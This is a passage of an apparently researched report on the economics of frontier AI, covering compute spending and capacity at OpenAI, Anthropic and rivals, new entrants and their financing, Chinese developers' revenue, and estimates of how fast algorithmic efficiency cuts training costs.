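None of these shares is precise. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video-generating model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6 to 24%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research. Z.ai's total covers computing it bought from others but not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12%.

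Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's $5 billion from press figures of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". It counted the second item as $2 billion, assuming that it was one year's charge on hardware written off over two years. If the hardware were written off over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%.

All three shares also measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs. Final runs would therefore make up a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the final run would be the main expense only if the figures for all three companies were very wrong in the same direction.

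If companies spend most of the money finding out what works, the research budget is a much bigger barrier to leading than the price of any one training run. A start-up with $500 million could have paid for the computing in a run like Grok 4's. To search for new methods on the scale OpenAI did in 2024, it would have needed $5 billion a year, with no guarantee of finding any.

The same figures are encouraging for a follower that can skip many of the experiments. Such a company would be expected to spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final runs, and Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

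In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could complete over 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Developers can use such sites for bigger runs and for many more experiments.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

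Anthropic's figures are the best available because it had to file a prospectus, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

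| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (expected) | about $19 billion (first nine months) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are press reports of cloud spending collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Josh You estimates that compute spending grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both rates are faster than the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues measured for the cost of the largest final training runs.

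Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 was for R&D, and that the company estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.45 billion on R&D compute in those six months, compared with about $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

Part of the increase in the third quarter reflects high prices, so spending may have grown faster than the number of chips it paid for. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total. Rijo quotes the company as blaming these purchases for most of its $567 million operating loss, which followed an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

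Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Its amended prospectus of November 2 put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Forlini had counted $542 billion to $567 billion in the October version, which left the full total blank. The new total includes about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud business. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend that much.

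Much of the new money is for Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic will lease data centres that partners build and manage for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects this to replace its expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Even Anthropic's proposed share sale, a record, is modest by comparison. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of computing at the third quarter's rate.

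OpenAI has published less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. If it did the same in 2026, and final runs again took a tenth of R&D compute, it would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs that year. Either share could change, but the estimate is another reason to think that a single run now costs somewhere near $1 billion, which is still a small part of the budget.

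### How much computing the five largest developers have

Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because companies pay different prices for different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates capacity directly, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by rated 8-bit operations per second. The estimates cover all the chips the developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers, whether owned or rented.

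| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these figures by assuming that those OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the estimate from power.

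The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for the chips that Amazon and Google design themselves. Two Amazon campuses probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

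It is hard to decide how much of Google's and Meta's computing power to count. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind, its AI lab, shares the rest with other internal uses, such as recommending videos, so it didn't necessarily have more compute than OpenAI. Meta also needs a large share of its chips to choose posts and ads.

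By the median estimates, the largest of the five companies had less than three times as much computing capacity as the smallest. Any of them had enough capacity for a training run like Grok 4's, which used 246 million H100-hours. If the work could have been spread over every chip, that run would have taken about six days on a fleet the size of OpenAI's, or 17 days on one the size of SpaceXAI's.

The order has probably changed since. xAI, which had the smallest fleet of the five, now belongs to SpaceX. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Forlini reports that after further deals, by October Anthropic had arranged access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through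 2029.

### Is their share of the world's computing growing?

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. The five developers would then have used between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute. Using slightly earlier and more tentative estimates, Epoch AI judged that they probably used less than half.

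Other language-model developers and companies running open-weight models used some of the remaining supply, and areas such as biology, image generation and advertising also use a great deal of AI. So a few companies used a very large part of the supply, but not all of it.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, so OpenAI's share rose, reaching 10 to 15% at the end of the year. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. There is too little data to measure a trend for Google DeepMind and Meta. The world's supply is unlikely to match OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth soon, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

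If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Well before then, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could build. In 2026, companies were already investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of the world's economic output. To keep the leaders' computing power growing fourfold a year from that point, investment would have to more than double annually, even with chips improving. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

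A newcomer would run short of computing capacity much sooner, because cloud companies have already committed much of what remains under long-term contracts. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

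## Which companies entered, and who paid for them?

Despite scarce chips and the leaders' large budgets, six younger companies released models between 2024 and 2026 that people seriously compared with the best. A hedge fund paid for one, and a satellite-internet business eventually paid for another. Most forecasters in 2023 had not expected funding from such sources. About as many start-ups gave up over the same period.

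### Six entrants and their money

| Company | Founded | First model near the frontier | Who paid | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), China | 2019 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Private and state investors, then a Hong Kong listing that raised about $560 million | Partly owned, partly bought from others |
| MiniMax, China | 2021 | M2, October 2025 | Private investors, then a Hong Kong listing that raised about $620 million | Mostly rented |
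| xAI, US | 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | Elon Musk and private investors (at least $32 billion by January 2026), lenders, then SpaceX | Its own data centres, after renting from Oracle |
| DeepSeek, China | 2023 | V3, December 2024 | The hedge fund High-Flyer, then outside investors | Its parent's chips at first |
| Moonshot AI, China | 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Alibaba and venture capital | Public cloud and its own centres |
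| Mistral AI, France | 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Venture capital, then the chip-equipment maker ASML; over €2.5 billion by September 2025 | Rented at first, with its own data centre planned |

The model column is a rough judgement, since nobody has agreed how close to the leaders counts as near.

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek at first, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). High-Flyer had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its trading research, so the company could do without outside investors for its first years. But by September 2026 DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, with a reported valuation of $74 billion.

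According to Liu and Han's (2025) *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*, Tsinghua University incubated Z.ai, which released its first language model in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Z.ai and MiniMax both went public in January 2026 while making large losses. Fortune (2026) put Z.ai's latest annual revenue at about $105 million and its loss at $680 million, but by April its shares had risen more than 570% from their initial price, and MiniMax's had risen more than 470%. Neither company planned to become profitable in the foreseeable future, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

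Fundraising also grew as share prices rose. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025, and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) through listings and private rounds in the first eight months of 2026. These are estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion in those eight months.

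These sums are still modest by American standards. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it*. Those two rounds alone came to about seven times what the four Chinese companies raised in eight months.

Some newer American start-ups raised billions of dollars before they had anything to sell. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025. Investors in both were betting that a few well-known researchers would find something larger companies had missed.

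Large companies also entered, and they could fund their models with money from other businesses. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Alibaba released a model that The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* described as leading-edge. By October, three more big Chinese technology companies were developing language models from scratch. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Meta had released open-weight models since 2023 but fell behind. In late 2025 it made frontier AI a priority again and offered leading researchers enormous pay packages.

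### The start-ups that left

Three well-funded American start-ups stopped competing within five months of one another in 2024. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. In early March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4, and less than two weeks later Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. Inflection had just paid for a good training run, so the price of one can't be what stopped it. But its chatbot, Pi, was free, so every further model would have depended on investors putting in more money.

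Adept, which built models to operate other software, had raised about $415 million when Amazon hired its founders that June. Adept said that continuing its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for models. In August, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company that had raised about $190 million, and bought a licence to its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would make more use of models trained by others.

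These three start-ups had raised about $2 billion between them, less than half of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Each lost its leaders to a company that already had the money and the chips. This largely matches Cottier's warning that rising costs would strengthen companies that were already powerful.

Later exits attracted less attention. In Germany, Aleph Alpha turned from building large models to helping companies and governments use AI. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models by early 2025, and Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine. Both were among the start-ups that the Chinese press called the "AI Tigers". Caixin Global (2025) reported that several Tigers had left the race to build general-purpose models, while others stayed in it through stock-market listings despite heavy losses.

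The surviving companies weren't obviously in better financial health. Z.ai, for example, lost more than twelve times its revenue in the first half of 2025. It survived because investors were willing to cover its losses, and by 2026 they were eager to do so.

### xAI and the price of entering by capital

xAI is the clearest test of whether money could buy a place at the frontier. It began in 2023 with Elon Musk's wealth and reputation, but without a model, a data centre or a hyperscaler as a backer. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November, and the record-sized Grok 4 only 20 months later.

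Speed mattered as much as money. xAI brought the first cluster of its Colossus data centre in Memphis online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX contrasts this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. The comparison somewhat favours Colossus, since xAI put its first cluster in an existing factory building. Still, a developer that sets up its chips many months sooner gets more use out of them before better ones appear.

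xAI's first cluster had about 100,000 H100 chips, which would have cost $3.4 billion at the launch price. Spending then rose quickly. In 2025, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI's earlier results and the social network X, had capital spending of $12.7 billion, revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

xAI borrowed part of the money on poor terms. The fixed-rate notes yielded roughly 12% and the floating-rate debt cost 7 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. An xAI subsidiary also leased chips from Valor, an investment firm whose chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Fortune (2026) found three such leases with total payments close to $20 billion. SpaceX guarantees them, which suggests that xAI could not have got the same financing on its own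 credit.

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX repaid xAI's expensive debt with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term funding. Its stock market listing in June raised $86.2 billion. It then sold bonds, mostly to repay the bridge loan, as Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reports. xAI had reached the frontier without a hyperscaler, but within three years it belonged to a much larger company with a profitable business. SpaceX's connectivity segment, mainly the satellite-internet service Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, too little to cover the AI segment's loss, which was $2 billion larger.

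In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments for the first two months. One full monthly payment is more than the $818 million that SpaceX's whole AI segment earned in the first quarter. Ten full payments would roughly cover the segment's capital spending for 2025, not counting electricity and other running costs.

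If all the chips are available around the clock, Anthropic is paying about $5.27 per GPU-hour. That is more than twice the rate for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026, though some of the chips may be newer and faster than H100s. Epoch AI suspected the price included a large premium.

Revenue from SpaceX's AI segment was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, which Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes partly to computing leased to Anthropic and Google. At the rate in the May agreement, Anthropic alone would account for about half of that revenue. SpaceX doesn't publish a breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much came from its own models. Capital spending on AI was $16.44 billion, more than double the revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

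Entering the market with capital is less risky than the forecasters assumed, because an entrant whose models sell poorly can still recover much of its spending by renting out its chips, at least while chips are scarce. But this does less for competition when the leading companies are the ones renting, since they get the computing. Either side can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period. SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models, which it says it is still developing, or Anthropic could leave SpaceX with idle hardware and debts to pay.

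### Did a frontier developer need a hyperscaler?

DeepSeek and xAI both got near the frontier without the backing of a hyperscaler, so such backing is not strictly necessary for a frontier developer. xAI rented computing from Oracle until at least 2024, but only as an ordinary customer.

The weaker claim, that such backing helps a great deal, has more support. Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, owned shares in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Microsoft also made a small investment in Mistral. Of the six entrants in the table, only DeepSeek and xAI had no large cloud company behind them, and xAI eventually needed SpaceX's backing.

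Owning the hardware mattered less. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. At the end of 2025, Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented in total, but Meta was still trying to catch up. It had also begun to sign large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

But unlike renting a few hundred chips by the hour, renting on this scale requires the cloud company to build a data centre first, and it wants to be sure that the tenant will pay for years. A developer without a long record of profits therefore needs someone to vouch for it, and the large companies became involved again by doing so.

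### How Anthropic borrowed ahead of its revenue

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Anthropic borrowed almost none of this directly.

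The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic promised to lease for five years. A company set up solely for this purpose borrows from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the lenders can claim the chips as collateral if it stops paying. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the hardware.

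Broadcom, which supplies the chips and profits when more of them are sold, guarantees most of the loan. The debt has three parts:

- $6 billion, at 1 percentage point above the yield on US government bonds, with Broadcom's guarantee
- $24 billion at 5.75%, also with the guarantee
- $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without the guarantee and repaid last

Broadcom's exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion. The gap between the last two rates, 2.75 percentage points, is the most the guarantee could be worth to lenders, because holders of the cheaper debt are also repaid first. On $24 billion, that would be at most $660 million a year.

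Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion before construction. In each, a developer with a site and a power connection borrows to build, and the cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished building and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. One project, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% on its debt. Epoch AI thinks lenders there may worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

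Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. Anthropic's deal supports that fairly well for Anthropic, and some investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers. Broadcom guaranteed about 87% of the money for the chips, and both Broadcom and Google had commercial reasons to help Anthropic expand. xAI, which borrowed earlier and without such a guarantor, paid around 12% interest. The deals differ in other ways, but the wide gap in rates suggests that a powerful supplier's support helps a company borrow much more cheaply.

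The case also weakens the reinvestment step in the forecasters' argument. Anthropic didn't have to wait for profits, because lenders accepted its promise of future payments. In principle a newcomer could do the same, but lenders will more readily believe that promise from a company whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

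### What the Chinese developers earn

China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The table gives estimates for mid-2026. A company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Gross margin |
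|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | – |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 | – |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion | 163 | 45% |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and leave out other income from AI. These differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The six companies' combined revenue for a year, about $11 billion, is slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

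Low prices are part of the reason, and open weights make them hard to raise. According to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash for anyone to download on 26 August 2026, and other companies were selling access to it within hours. By 15 September, 26 other companies were selling access, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, Z.ai's share of the model's usage fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

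Moonshot has tried to get around this with its licence for Kimi K3. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It was reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. Courts might not enforce the licence, because the law on who owns a model's parameters is unsettled.

Alibaba and ByteDance are better placed to carry on, because a free model can bring customers to their cloud services or keep people looking at their advertisements. But investment is using up cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later. China's AI build-out is still only 15–20% as large as the American one, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining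 China's AI Financing*.

The Chinese start-ups depend much more on investors' expectations. Investors have some reason for confidence in Z.ai, since its annualised revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August 2026. DeepSeek is valued at 163 times its revenue, almost entirely because of what it might earn later. State-owned funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, which gives the industry some protection if other investors lose confidence. A long fall in share prices would still threaten Z.ai and MiniMax well before it threatened Alibaba.

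## How did a given level of capability become cheaper to train?

Training a model of a given quality becomes several times cheaper every year, which is partly why the Chinese start-ups could release models close to the frontier on a fraction of the leaders' revenue. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run in late 2024 cost about $5.6 million at rental prices for the chips. Researchers disagree about how fast the cost falls and why. The reasons matter for companies trying to catch up, because some of the savings are available to anyone, while other savings go mainly to developers that already have a lot of compute.

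### Four causes

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms and better data reduce the operations needed. Cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic increase the number a dollar buys.

Algorithms here include the model's design, the method of adjusting its parameters, and the balance between its size and the amount of training text. Better data means text from which the model learns more per token, for example because the developer has removed junk and duplicates. Most measurements can't separate the effects of algorithms and data, so researchers usually report them together as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

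Hardware has improved more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and Epoch AI estimates about 1.3-fold a year for AI chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes only 1.25-fold a year until 2030, or 1.1-fold if the shortage of memory chips lasts. Memory makes up 40 to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. H100 rental prices also rose that winter, so for some months a dollar bought less computing than before.

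Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer digits. In theory, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed. A developer can make each switch only once, so lower precision can't keep cutting the cost of training for many years.

### Cheaper to use and cheaper to train

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model on the benchmark's questions, not of training one. Better serving software or thinner profit margins can lower it without making training cheaper.

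Developers spend more on training to make their models cheaper to use. They train a smaller model on far more text than would be the best use of the training compute. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much. The cost of training seems to have fallen much less than the price, from $40 million or $78 million for GPT-4's final run, depending on the estimate, to a few tens of millions of dollars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

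*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for hardware (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). That is close to the measured rate for pre-training. Cheaper chips, competition and other causes would have to explain the rest of a 13-fold fall, although the two figures may not cover the same models or tests.

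### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

The standard early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same three collections of text. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives a model's error in predicting text as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

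N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants.

Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. Suppose a model from 2020 with a billion parameters predicts text as well as a similar model from 2018 with two billion. The newer model's effective size is then two billion parameters, because the methods of 2020 made each parameter twice as effective. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the error of models left out of the fit.

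In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses roughly this range.

At a rate like this, the gain would compound to about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues advised caution about that total because they observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also found that larger models and datasets contributed more than better methods, accounting for 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction.

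Their equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Ho later acknowledged, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this assumption is clearly false and that Parker Whitfill's critique of it could be devastating. Whitfill argued that correcting for it might change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many benchmarks, rather than prediction error, to place models on a single capability scale. Among models trained with the same recipe, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points of capability. At fixed compute, the best models gained 0.297 points a year. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. A different way of choosing the best models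 gave a ninefold annual fall, with estimates from 3 to 40.

Post-training is the largest gap in all these estimates, because developers publish very little about the compute they use for it. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Where the gains come from

A tenfold yearly gain seems too high. As Ho points out, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3's training would be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and their differences don't look big enough to explain such a large gain.

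In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contribution of individual improvements. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would predict 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small. One explanation for the gap is that some methods help much more at large scale.

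In experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The saving grew because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. If the old design's error is proportional to C^−a and the new one's to C^−b, where C is compute, then the saving grows in proportion to C^(1−a/b). With a/b at 0.75, every 10,000-fold increase in the old design's compute would make the saving ten times as large.

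Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most extra compute into larger models, until Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total reduction of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

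The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves are extrapolated several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than tuning Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two size-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

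If this is right, part of the measured progress comes from growth in compute. A developer that trained the same kind of model with more compute every year, but never improved its methods, would appear to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, and no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Large developers therefore also gained more from the same discoveries than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small amount of compute, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. This slower progress hurts a university group with a few chips much more than a company like DeepSeek, which trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 models in the extrapolation.

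Better data is the other explanation. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025, combined with each year's public text collections. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the computing needed for a given capability 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. In 2019, the standard collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers could start from scrapes of the whole web and train a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

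Better data and methods together cut the cost of training to a given level of capability 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate savings would give. Patel and Han suspect that clean data matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think that better methods mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't detect.

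| Source | What they measured | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores on one scale | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold | – |
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models, public methods and data | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
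| Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence, with post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 |

The experiments show slower efficiency gains than the surveys of real models. The experiments leave out post-training and most synthetic data, and Patel and Han's were also too small to show the gains that come with scale. For pre-training, a reasonable cautious estimate seems to be that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If hardware performance per dollar also improves 1.3-fold a year, the dollar cost would fall about fourfold a year, which matches Amodei's guess for training costs overall.

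### Do some developers have better methods than others?

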